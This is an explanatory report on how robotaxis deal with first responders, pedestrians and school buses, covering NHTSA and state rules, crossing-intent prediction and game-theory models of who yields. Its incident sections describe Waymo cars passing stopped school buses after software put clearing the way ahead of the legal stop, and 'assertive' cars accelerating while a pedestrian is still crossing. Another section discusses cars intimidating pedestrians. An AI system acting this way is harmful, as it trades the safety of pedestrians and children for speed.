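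Waymo has trained more than 35,000 first responders in person, and this helps. Without a procedure to follow, the officer on Nueces Street might have taken far longer to move the car. But Jalopnik's writer, who has trained as a first responder, complains that if a car doesn't respond, Waymo's material offers little advice beyond calling a number on its side. In *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), the City and County of San Francisco had made a similar complaint about training by Waymo and Cruise, and had also asked for faster geofences and better perception of caution tape, cones and wires.

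Complaints have also come from cities where Waymo has not yet started service. In December 2026, firefighters in Portland, Oregon, wanted the city council to address their concerns before allowing the cars, according to Z100 Portland's *Firefighter Concerns Over Waymo* (2026).

### NHTSA's letter

On 8 July 2026, Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to the developers of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. He said cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. He wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". He called the failures a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term meaning that a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough.

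A fleet in a large city can expect to meet emergency crews all the time, and San Francisco had asked developers to fix several of the same problems three years earlier. Morrison's argument is therefore convincing, although the problems may not be easy to solve.

Fischer (2026) points out in *Green Lights and Red Flags* that the letter named no company and set no performance standard. Morrison promised to schedule meetings by the end of July to hear developers' solutions, and threatened enforcement against companies that didn't act. Neither NHTSA nor the developers appear to have published the solutions offered.

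On 30 July, NHTSA announced the first update to its safety guidance since 2017 and invited public comments on how self-driving cars should interact with first responders. In the same package, it allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years. Zoox's robotaxis have no steering wheel, so a police officer couldn't have driven one off Nueces Street.

Kevin Mullin, a congressman from California, introduced a bill in July that would go further than the letter. Companies would have to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds and comply within two minutes with geofences, which could last up to 72 hours. The bill would also give NHTSA two years to set minimum standards for how the cars themselves must support first responders. These standards would be the most significant part, because a company couldn't meet them just by hiring more people to answer the hotline.

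### What California requires

California already had hotline and geofence rules, based on a 2024 law. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reprints the current text alongside the version that will replace it in 2028.

Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Each car must also carry a two-way voice link that lets officials beside it reach a person just as quickly. That person must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as directed. Company staff therefore have to understand what the official wants and choose the right command.

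The geofence rule is weaker than the department's announcement suggests. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that cars already inside a geofence "must exit" and that no others may enter. But the law gives the company two minutes to "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area" and sets no deadline for the last car to be out. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department had proposed a stricter definition of the area to avoid, but cut it back after commenters objected that it went beyond the law.

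A company that sends the order after 90 seconds has therefore met the deadline, even if one of its cars stays in the area for another ten minutes. The department can still restrict or suspend the company's permit for the delay. Until April 2026, it could only suspend or revoke permits, which it rarely did. It can now also limit a fleet's size, its hours or the roads it uses, as it did in November when it banned Waymo from freeways.

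Police can also issue a "notice of noncompliance" when a self-driving car breaks a traffic law, for example by failing to give way to an ambulance. The officer leaves the notice with the registration papers in the car, and the company has to send it to the department within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as a danger to others. The rules specify no penalty, and the police don't have to send a copy themselves, so the department may depend on the company to report its own violation.

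Companies must also report "immobilizations", including whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle. An immobilization is when a car in a traffic lane can't continue and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. The first Waymo in Austin would have counted because an officer drove it away, but the four or five at Guadalupe probably wouldn't have if remote assistance only gave them advice and they then drove off by themselves.

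Governor Newsom signed SB 1246 on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2028, it will require companies to send a technician immediately if a car obstructs traffic or emergency access, or if an emergency official asks for one. Conklin (2026) notes in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that current law doesn't require them to send anyone. Under the new law, city attorneys and county counsel will be able to sue for up to $5,000 each time a company fails to send a technician immediately. They will also be able to seek up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician.

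Thirty minutes is a reasonable time for a technician to cross a city, but it is very long for someone waiting for an ambulance. If California's new law had applied to the Austin shooting, the car on Nueces Street would not have incurred the larger fine, because it was gone in under three minutes, according to Waymo. The fine might not have applied to the car at the Redwood City grass fire either, since moving that car took about 30 minutes.

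SB 1246 adds one requirement for the vehicle itself, which applies to commercial robotaxis with no manual controls. Remote staff must be able to move them as officials direct, switch them off and keep them still, or put them into neutral so that officials can push them. Companies will also have to acknowledge geofence messages within two minutes and send the department their technicians' response times every quarter. The department will publish summaries for each company, which should make it easier to tell whether complaints like Carroll's reflect a wider trend.

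### What Texas requires

Texas barred its cities from regulating self-driving cars in 2017, so Austin can't adopt rules like California's. Since 28 May 2026, state law has required companies that run the cars commercially to have an authorisation from the state (Texas DMV, *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*). The Texas DMV can suspend or revoke an authorisation, and since June it has taken complaints from the public online (Texas DMV, *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements*, 2026).

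To get an authorisation in Texas, a company certifies that its cars comply with state traffic law, which includes giving way to emergency vehicles, and that they can reach a "minimal risk condition", usually a safe stop, if the system fails. A car that has stopped safely may still block an ambulance. *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* lists these requirements but no time limit for answering calls or clearing a geofence. The listed requirements therefore demand more of the car than of the company's staff, and Texas initially relies on the company's own word that they are met.

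The staff's part is mostly in the emergency plan. Each company must certify that the Texas Department of Public Safety, the state police agency, has received a plan for how first responders should deal with its cars. By February 2026, the agency had posted plans from Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and others, according to its *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). An officer can learn from a plan how to get into a stalled car and whom to call, which is what worked on Nueces Street. Austin's officials can also keep asking for 1,000-foot geofences, but the city can't make a rule to punish a company that draws a smaller one.

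## Predicting pedestrians and agreeing who goes first

When a man stands beside a crossing looking at his phone, a robotaxi has to predict whether he will step out, with no police officer or traffic cones to guide it. His decision may depend partly on how the car is moving.

### From a detection to a forecast

Perception software supplies the man's position, speed and heading, and his key points give his posture. Waymo's *Utilizing key point and pose estimation for the task of autonomous driving* explains that it helps to measure the head and body separately because the head often points to where a person plans to go, while the body shows which way they are already moving.

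The forecast consists of several possible paths, each with a probability. For the man at the kerb, the software might give an 80% chance that he stays put for the next four seconds, 15% that he walks straight across, and 5% that he starts and then stops halfway. People do cross in stages. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) describes pedestrians who cross a wide road lane by lane, waiting in between. A single average path would be useless, because averaging a position on the near kerb with one on the far kerb would place the man in the middle of the road.

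The planner then looks for a speed that is safe against these paths. Suppose the car takes half a second to react and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. From 10 metres per second (22 mph), it needs 17.5 metres to stop. If it is closer than that to the pedestrian, it must either slow down or rely on him to stay where he is. At 2 metres from him, it could be going only about 2.5 metres per second, a jogging pace, to be safe against every move he might make.

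No planner can guarantee that a car will avoid everyone who might step off a pavement. *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars*, a philosopher's essay for the World Economic Forum, points out that any car going faster than walking pace can't avoid a child who runs out at the last second. The planner has to weigh the probability of each path a pedestrian might take against the harm it would lead to, so it needs reliable probabilities. A 15% chance that a pedestrian will cross is a good reason to slow down. If the pedestrian looks up, sees the car and steps back, the probability falls and the car can speed up again.

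### How early software can predict a crossing

*Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (2026) distinguishes a person's intention to cross from a prediction that they will be on the road. Someone can intend to cross and still wait half a minute for a gap. Most research tries to predict the crossing itself, one or two seconds ahead.

At that range, the scores are high. *TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026) describes a model that was right 93% of the time on PIE, a set of dashcam recordings from downtown Toronto. But a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 10 to 20 metres in one or two seconds, roughly the distance it needs to stop.

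In *GLANCE-LT*, Vinkestijn and You (2026) therefore looked two to four seconds ahead. They first checked what people in the Toronto recordings were doing four seconds before they crossed. Of those who went on to cross, 73% had their head turned to the road, compared with 37% of those who didn't. Movement was much less informative, since 38% of the crossers were moving towards the road, compared with 30% of the others. The difference in movement widened only in the last two seconds.

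Their system gives a vision-language model eight frames of video, with a red box around the pedestrian, and asks it to check seven cues, such as gaze, traffic lights and whether other people are crossing. It then combines the model's answer with a prediction from a program that tracks movement. The combined system was right 87% of the time one second ahead and 81% of the time four seconds ahead. The four-second result is only eight percentage points better than always predicting "won't cross", because 73% of the people in that test did not cross.

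The system also did much worse on recordings from other places. Vinkestijn and You tested it on JAAD, a collection of clips from North America and Europe, without training it on any of them. One of their measures is how often the system gives a higher score to a person who will cross than to one who won't. Guessing would get this right 50% of the time. When predicting four seconds ahead, the system got it right 84% of the time in Toronto and 56% on JAAD. JAAD had only 59 examples at that range, but the result at three seconds was almost as poor.

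Landry and Akhloufi found a smaller drop when they trained one model on both collections. Its accuracy in Toronto fell from 93% to 88%, partly because they had to leave out the car's speed, which JAAD doesn't record as a number. An older model trained the same way predicted that everyone in JAAD would cross. All these systems use about half a second of video from a single camera. A robotaxi with lidar can follow a person for much longer, so its forecasts are probably better, but Waymo's description of its key points includes no accuracy figures.

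The most useful cue in Vinkestijn and You's list was the car's speed. Without any cues, their vision-language model had an F1 score of 0.31 when predicting four seconds ahead. With only the car's speed, it scored 0.56, about the same as with all seven cues. Probably either the human driver had already started slowing down for people who looked ready to cross, or people crossed because the car was slowing. Either way, this cue is of little use to a robotaxi that needs the forecast to decide whether to slow down.

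### Why separate forecasts make a car freeze

The simplest way to break this circularity is to forecast what each person would do if the car weren't there and plan a path around them. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) showed that this fails in a crowd. Once a scene is complicated enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops. They named this the freezing robot problem.

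Uncertainty is part of the cause. Software may be able to predict a pedestrian's position to within half a metre one second from now, but only to within several metres five seconds from now. In a crowd, the areas where each person might be soon grow until they overlap and leave no free space. Many researchers therefore tried to make the forecast for each pedestrian more precise.

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that even perfect forecasts of this kind would not be enough. Suppose two people are walking shoulder to shoulder down a corridor towards a robot. A perfect forecast of what they would do without the robot contains no gap, so the robot has to stop or get out of the way. But they would probably move apart to let it through. One robot that didn't allow for this hit a wall while trying to make room for people.

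A car at a busy crossing has a similar problem. Suppose it needs a gap of *t* seconds, and pedestrians never wait for it and arrive at random, at an average rate of *r* per second. The car's average wait is (e^(*rt*) − 1 − *rt*)/*r* seconds. If it needs six seconds and someone arrives every three seconds on average, it waits about 13 seconds. If someone arrives every second, three times as often, it waits more than six and a half minutes, about 30 times as long.

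Joint prediction avoids this by forecasting the paths of the car and the people together. Suppose the car and a pedestrian are each equally likely to go or wait. Software that treats these choices as independent predicts that both will go, and collide, in a quarter of cases. In practice this rarely happens, because each side watches the other and adjusts. A joint forecast therefore gives very little probability to combinations of paths that come too close, and more to those where one side makes room. The planner then follows the car's path from a likely combination.

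Trautman tested this idea with a small robot in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology, recording 488 runs during busy periods. With nearly one person per square metre, the robot using joint prediction did about as well as one that people steered by remote control. A planner that forecast each person's movement separately behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

This is good evidence that people make room for a slow robot and that a planner should expect them to. It is weaker evidence about cars, because wrongly expecting a pedestrian to move aside is much more serious than wrongly expecting a diner to. Joint prediction also assumes that the other person is responding to the vehicle, but a pedestrian at the kerb may not have noticed it.

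### A crossing game

A joint forecast can show that somebody will probably give way without showing who. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, is one way to study this. Suppose a car and a pedestrian reach a crossing at the same moment, and each must go or yield without knowing what the other will do. Each loses 1 point for yielding, because of the delay, and 100 points if they collide. Whoever goes while the other yields loses nothing.

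| | Pedestrian goes | Pedestrian yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Car goes** | Each loses 100 | Car loses 0, pedestrian loses 1 |
| **Car yields** | Car loses 1, pedestrian loses 0 | Each loses 1 |

If the pedestrian goes with probability *q*, the car's expected loss is 100*q* if it goes and 1 if it yields. The two are equal when *q* is 1%. The same calculation applies to the pedestrian, so there is an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, in which each goes at random 1% of the time. Both yield in 98.01% of encounters, exactly one goes in 1.98%, and they collide in 0.01%, or one in 10,000.

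If everybody knows that the car always yields, the pedestrian should always go, because they lose nothing by going and 1 by waiting. The car can't do better by changing its behaviour, since it would lose 100 instead of 1 by driving at someone who always goes. This is also an equilibrium, but the car loses 1 every time, and it never gets across if there is a steady stream of pedestrians.

Millard-Ball (2018) used this kind of reasoning in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* to predict how driverless cars would change city streets. In his model, pedestrians give way to human drivers but claim the right to cross in front of self-driving cars. He explained in UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* that pedestrians know a self-driving car won't be drunk or distracted and will follow the law. This could make city centres much more pleasant to walk in, but also make robotaxis too slow to be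 worth taking.

Millard-Ball had not tested the prediction on a street. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* notes that the prediction assumes pedestrians can tell which cars are driverless. It was reasonable to doubt this when few such cars existed, but a Waymo is now easy to recognise by the sensors on its roof.

*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) extended the one-off choice into a series of choices made as the two sides approach each other. Its model, Sequential Chicken, is named after the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. On each turn, each side moves forward one or two squares. Software works backwards from the squares where they would collide to find the best choice at each earlier position.

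In the solution, each side becomes more likely to slow down as they get closer. As soon as only one slows, the other goes first. Fox and colleagues also showed that if the two sides can signal only through their positions, the best strategies must include some chance of a collision, because otherwise neither side would have a reason to yield.

In the simple game, if a collision is *C* times as bad as yielding, each side goes with probability 1/*C* and they collide with probability 1/*C*². Taken literally, with *C* at 100, this means a fleet giving 500,000 rides a week, with one such encounter per ride, would have 50 collisions a week. Raising *C* to a million reduces the chance of a collision to one in a trillion, but both sides then yield almost every time and stand waiting for each other, so they need a safe way to break the tie.

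### How people behave in experiments

Fox's group has tested the model on people in several ways. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) describes a laboratory experiment in which pairs of people walked towards each other and had to settle who would pass first. Only 11% of their moves departed from the model's best strategy. But the model's best fit to their moves implied that they considered a collision only about as bad as losing three seconds, probably because they treated the task as a competition. People who faced a virtual car through a headset cared far more about avoiding a collision than about saving time.

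Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, report the first test of the model with a physical driverless vehicle. They asked 27 people to cross its path 20 times each. The vehicle, a small one-passenger car, chose between full and half speed using Sequential Chicken. For safety, its top speed was 0.2 metres per second, and the walkers had to place one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to a similar degree. A person on board could cut the power at any time.

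The pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to collide in 572 of the 5,773 recorded moments, and the pedestrian passed first in 57% of those. The probability that the pedestrian had yielded rose from about zero at 4 metres from the collision point to almost one near it, much as the model predicts. In the best fit, a collision was again only as bad as a three-second delay.

That 57% is a poor guide to who would win on a street, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contest close. The shape of the curve is also weak evidence of strategic thinking, since people might slow down as they near any moving object. A collision at a seventh of normal walking pace or less would hardly hurt, and three people admitted pushing forward just to test the emergency stop.

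The experiment therefore shows that a vehicle can play the game in real time, but not whether pedestrians take advantage of a cautious robotaxi. Other studies suggest that at first they don't. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a virtual-reality experiment by Dommes and colleagues in which 30 younger and 30 older adults started later and took longer to cross in front of driverless cars. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) reports on three studies that used real cars with the driver hidden from view. In one, people were less comfortable crossing in front of the apparently driverless car, while in the other two they crossed much as usual.

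These results don't refute Millard-Ball, because his argument depends on people learning that the cars always stop. Someone meeting a driverless car for the first time has good reason to be wary. A better test would follow the same people over months of living among robotaxis.

Recordings of real streets are harder to interpret. *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset* (Al-Haideri and Farooq, 2026) studied 137 people who crossed in front of test cars in Boston and Singapore. Its model used speeds, distances and angles to estimate whether each person was speeding up or slowing down at a given moment. It was right 58% of the time, compared with 52% for always choosing the more common answer. The model had no information about where people were looking, which may explain many of its errors.

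### Signals from a car without a driver

A car can settle who goes first by slowing down early. Suppose it is 40 metres from a crossing and travelling at 10 metres per second. If it starts braking gently at once, at 1.25 metres per second squared, it will stop at the line and will lose a quarter of its speed in the first two seconds. If it waits until it is 12.5 metres away and then brakes hard, it will stop at the same place, but the pedestrian will have watched it approach at full speed for nearly three seconds with no way of knowing that it was going to stop.

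*A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle--Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) reports that in experiments, early braking made pedestrians more comfortable and let them start crossing sooner. It may also save the car time, because if the pedestrian sets off promptly, the car can speed up again without stopping completely.

According to *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025), pedestrians generally judge a driver's intentions first from cues such as the car's movement, then look for an explicit signal or follow what others do. With a human driver, that signal may be a glance or a nod. When Waymo began carrying passengers in San Antonio, the city published advice on sharing the road with cars that have no driver to make eye contact with (City of San Antonio, *Driverless Cars Have Come to San Antonio*, 2026).

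Pedestrians may try to make up for the lack of a driver with gestures of their own. Mahdi and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 2% of pedestrians used explicit gestures in ordinary traffic, and a virtual-reality study in which people gestured in 70% of encounters with driverless cars. Some of that difference may come from taking part in an experiment, but the difference still suggests that a robotaxi will have to read more gestures than a human driver does.

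Engineers have tried to replace the driver's signals with lights, symbols or text on the outside of the car. In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), 153 people chose how they would cross in front of a driverless car with and without such a display. With the display, the share who would cross immediately rose from 0.65% (one person) to 8.50% (13 people), and the share who would wait for the car to stop fell from 41% to 30%. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) adds that displays are particularly useful when the car is moving slowly or its behaviour is ambiguous.

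Study participants often get an explanation of the display that people on the street don't. *eHMI for All* (2026), for example, told participants beforehand that a strip of lights would blink when the car was going to let them cross. Somebody who has never seen the display might take the blinking for a warning. The 2024 review cites a recommendation to use displays only to show that it is safe to cross, because people are more likely to misunderstand a message that the car won't yield.

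Even a message that people understand can be dangerous, because it applies to only one car. In Dommes and colleagues' experiment, when a driverless car in the near lane gave way, people accepted shorter gaps in the far lane, where human-driven cars were approaching. A bright "safe to cross" sign could make this worse. A display showing only that the car is stopping would be safer, since it leaves people to check the other lanes.

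### Should a car ever press forward?

A car that sometimes presses forward could put pedestrians at risk to save its passengers time. Camara and Fox agree that deliberately causing an occasional crash would be unethical. They discuss milder ways to discourage people from blocking a car, such as sounding the horn, spraying water and driving uncomfortably close. People typically feel that someone within about 1.2 metres is in their personal space, so a car could make pedestrians slightly uncomfortable without touching them.

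Edging towards a pedestrian leaves little room for error. A car moving at 2 metres per second with a reaction time of half a second travels a metre before it starts to brake. The method also relies on the pedestrian noticing the car and being able to move. A blind person may not know that the car is getting closer, and a small child may not understand what it means.

Too much caution also causes harm. A car that won't move through a crowd can trap an ambulance behind it. If a car stops for people who weren't going to cross, they may decide to cross and step into the path of traffic in the next lane. If robotaxis became too slow to be useful, some passengers would drive themselves instead. That would probably be worse for pedestrians, because Waymo's cars reportedly injure far fewer of them than human drivers do.

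A car can signal that it is about to go without threatening anyone, by creeping forward slowly enough that it can always stop. At 1 metre per second, with the reaction time and braking used earlier, it can stop within 63 centimetres. A pedestrian who knew this could walk in front of the car, and it would have to wait. But the game leaves out courtesy, and the diners in Trautman's experiment made room for a robot that could not intimidate them. Waymo says it wants its cars to be somewhat assertive because this makes them more predictable, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*.

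Creeping forward is easiest to justify where the car has priority or where nobody clearly does, such as when a crowd is crossing a junction against the lights. At a marked crossing where drivers must legally give way, a car that edges towards someone waiting to cross pressures them to give up their right of way, even if it could stop in time.

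## How robotaxis have behaved around pedestrians and school buses

Waymo's cars injure far fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found that they had 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian than human drivers over 56.7 million rider-only miles, up to January 2025. By June 2026, Waymo had recorded 7 such crashes in 271.3 million miles, while average human drivers would have had 93 over the same distance.

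Waymo's researchers estimated the 93 from police records of crashes in the counties where Waymo's cars operate and the number of miles people drive there. They counted only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. They gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because dense neighbourhoods have more crashes per mile. They also raised the human figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates people never report to the police. A Waymo crash counts if anyone alleges an injury, however minor and regardless of who was at fault.

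The correction for unreported crashes is the easiest step to dispute, but without it the benchmark would fall only from 93 to about 63, and 7 crashes would still be 89% fewer. Chance adds more uncertainty because there were so few crashes. A count of 7 is compatible with a long-run average of about 3 to 14, so the true reduction is probably between 84% and 97%. The 2025 figure of 92% fewer crashes over 56.7 million miles was much less certain. At the current benchmark rate, human drivers would have had only about 19 such crashes over that distance, which means that Waymo had about two.

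Blocking an ambulance doesn't affect these figures, and neither does driving past a school bus while children are getting off, unless the Waymo hits someone.

### After the first impact

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

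A human driver might well have hit her too, but would probably not have driven off with her under the car. A driver who could no longer see her would have got out to look. Cruise's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and was no longer tracking the woman, so the car pulled over. That is sensible after a minor collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard.

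The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

A fatal crash in Dallas on 7 August 2026 began in a similar way. A car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Any count of deaths "involving" robotaxis would include this one, although another car hit him first.

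### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She hurried across the street between that car and a large SUV in front of it. A Waymo with nobody inside was coming the other way at 17 mph. She came from its left and had almost made it across when it hit her near its right headlight, despite braking. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

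Waymo said the car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her and that, according to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. If both drivers braked at 8 metres per second squared, close to the limit on a dry road, the Waymo would only have had to start braking about a quarter of a second sooner to produce that difference in speed, which is a believable advantage for a computer.

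However, the comparison assumes that the human driver would also have been going 17 mph. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that can slow from 17 mph to 6 mph in a given distance could stop completely in that distance from just under 16 mph (√(17² − 6²)). The crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) after a 15 mph zone had ended. If the Waymo had still been going 15 mph when the girl appeared at the same distance, it would probably have stopped before reaching her.

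There were good reasons for the car to keep going slowly, although it was within the speed limit and many human drivers speed up as soon as a slow zone ends. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given its surroundings, which is a better question than how quickly it braked.

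NHTSA is also examining what the car did after the impact. According to the NTSB, the car stopped almost immediately. A remote assistance worker called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. On this account, Waymo handled the aftermath much better than Cruise had in 2023. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it had not determined a probable cause when it published them in March.

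### Passing stopped school buses

American school buses have a folding stop sign, called a stop arm, on the left side. When children get on or off, the bus driver switches on flashing red lights and swings the arm out. Drivers behind the bus must stop, and so must oncoming drivers unless the road is divided. They must wait until the bus driver turns off the signals or the bus moves.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and down the bus's left side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, and NHTSA thought there had very likely been similar incidents.

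In November, Austin's school district told Waymo that its cars had passed stopped school buses 19 times that school year. In one case, the car passed while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, The Austin Chronicle reported. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were being picked up and dropped off. Waymo refused, saying its recent software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

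Waymo's recall report, filed with NHTSA on 10 December, explains what went wrong. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid getting in the way of "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. That design caused no known trouble with stop arms until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

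Waymo's software had wrongly ranked getting out of another vehicle's way above waiting for a school bus. Waymo removed that priority in an update, which it installed on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo later gave a similar ranking error as one of the two causes of its cars entering freeway construction zones.

Missy Cummings, who runs a robotics centre at George Mason University, suggested in an article carried by The Verge Today that the problem might be linked to Waymo's growing use of end-to-end learning, which she called "faddish". The recall report does show that a change to one part of the system produced bad behaviour in another, which is a known risk of training many parts together. But this can also happen in modular software, and the report doesn't mention end-to-end learning.

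### Violations after the fix

The school district complained that Waymo's updates were "not working as intended". Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo sent the district a reassuring letter on 5 November, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Those five do not clearly show that the updates had failed, because some cars didn't get the update until 17 November. But the violations continued into the new year, and by spring the district had issued at least 25 citations.

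One of the later cases had a different cause, a remote worker's mistake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo on East Oltorf Street in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). The November update couldn't have prevented this, since the car had stopped correctly and moved off only because of the worker's answer.

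The NTSB is reviewing this incident together with others in Austin, including one on 25 March that Talk 1370 reported. The review began in January. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

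Both statements can be true. The faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and almost a year then passed before NHTSA opened the new investigation. Even without the summer holidays, this later period had about four times as many school weeks, and the fleet's weekly mileage roughly doubled over the same time. More than half the incidents could therefore have come after the update even if each mile of driving had become much safer. NHTSA hasn't published the total, so outsiders can't calculate the rate, but the update clearly didn't end the violations.

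Human drivers often pass stopped school buses too. On East Oltorf Street, five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them while the Waymo was waiting. The Austin district recorded thousands of violations that school year, and officials said human drivers committed the vast majority, according to School Bus Fleet. Waymo's cars make up a tiny share of Austin's traffic, so this doesn't show that they are better. *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (Claims Journal, 2026) quotes Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, who said he was confident that the cars were safer than human drivers around school buses and pointed out that none of the incidents had involved a collision. Checking his claim would require knowing how often Waymos and human drivers encounter a stopped school bus, and how often each drives past.

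### Why a stop arm is hard to handle

A robotaxi can't store a school bus's stop arm on its map, as it can an ordinary stop sign, because the arm unfolds wherever the bus stops. The bus can also block the car's view of the arm. The Waymo in Atlanta came from the bus's right, while the stop arm was on the left, so the car had to rely on the flashing lights and the crossing arm, a bar that swings out from the front bumper to keep children from walking too close to the bus.

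When a city bus or delivery lorry blocks a lane, a good driver usually waits for a gap and goes round it, and a robotaxi needs to do the same. But it also has to recognise a school bus's flashing lights and small stop sign as a signal to stop and wait. It has to know whether the road is divided too, because that determines whether oncoming traffic must stop.

The biggest difficulty is that the people the bus's stop sign protects may be out of sight. A child who has just got off may be walking around the front of the bus, which is too tall to see over. The car would then detect a bus and an empty lane, but no pedestrian whose movements it could predict. A planner that compares paths by estimated collision risk would rate driving on as low-risk.

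That estimate would be badly wrong. Suppose a child runs out at 3 metres per second and the car's path is 1.5 metres from the side of the bus. The child reaches the car's path in half a second, so a car that takes half a second to react and is already level with the front of the bus won't have started braking. The law therefore requires drivers to stop whether or not they can see anyone. Software should also treat the bus's stop signal as a fixed command to wait, instead of weighing it against delay or obstructing another vehicle.

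The behaviour of other drivers can also mislead the car. A robotaxi can learn a lot from watching them at a junction where the traffic lights have failed, but copying them on East Oltorf Street would have led it to drive past the bus.

### More assertive driving

As the school-bus violations accumulated, people in San Francisco noticed that Waymos were driving less politely. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, describes two Waymos changing lanes in a tunnel and another making an illegal U-turn in front of the police. Marc Schreiber was on a crossing when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front. He guessed that the company had changed the programming.

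Waymo confirmed it had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that Waymo had to do this to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive become disruptive. He gave the example of a delivery lorry blocking the lane on a street with a double yellow line. Drivers aren't supposed to cross the line, but they also shouldn't hold up traffic. A person would go round the lorry, and Waymos now do the same.

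Ludwick's example is reasonable, and it fits the argument that a car that always yields may never get across a busy junction. But it doesn't justify accelerating while someone is still on the crossing. Waiting another second or two would barely have delayed the passenger, and Schreiber had no way of knowing whether the car was still tracking him. Ludwick wouldn't comment on specific incidents.

Even before the change, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported in December 2024 that Waymos often failed to yield when he tried to use a marked crossing near his home. Fowler recorded more than a dozen instances, according to *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024).

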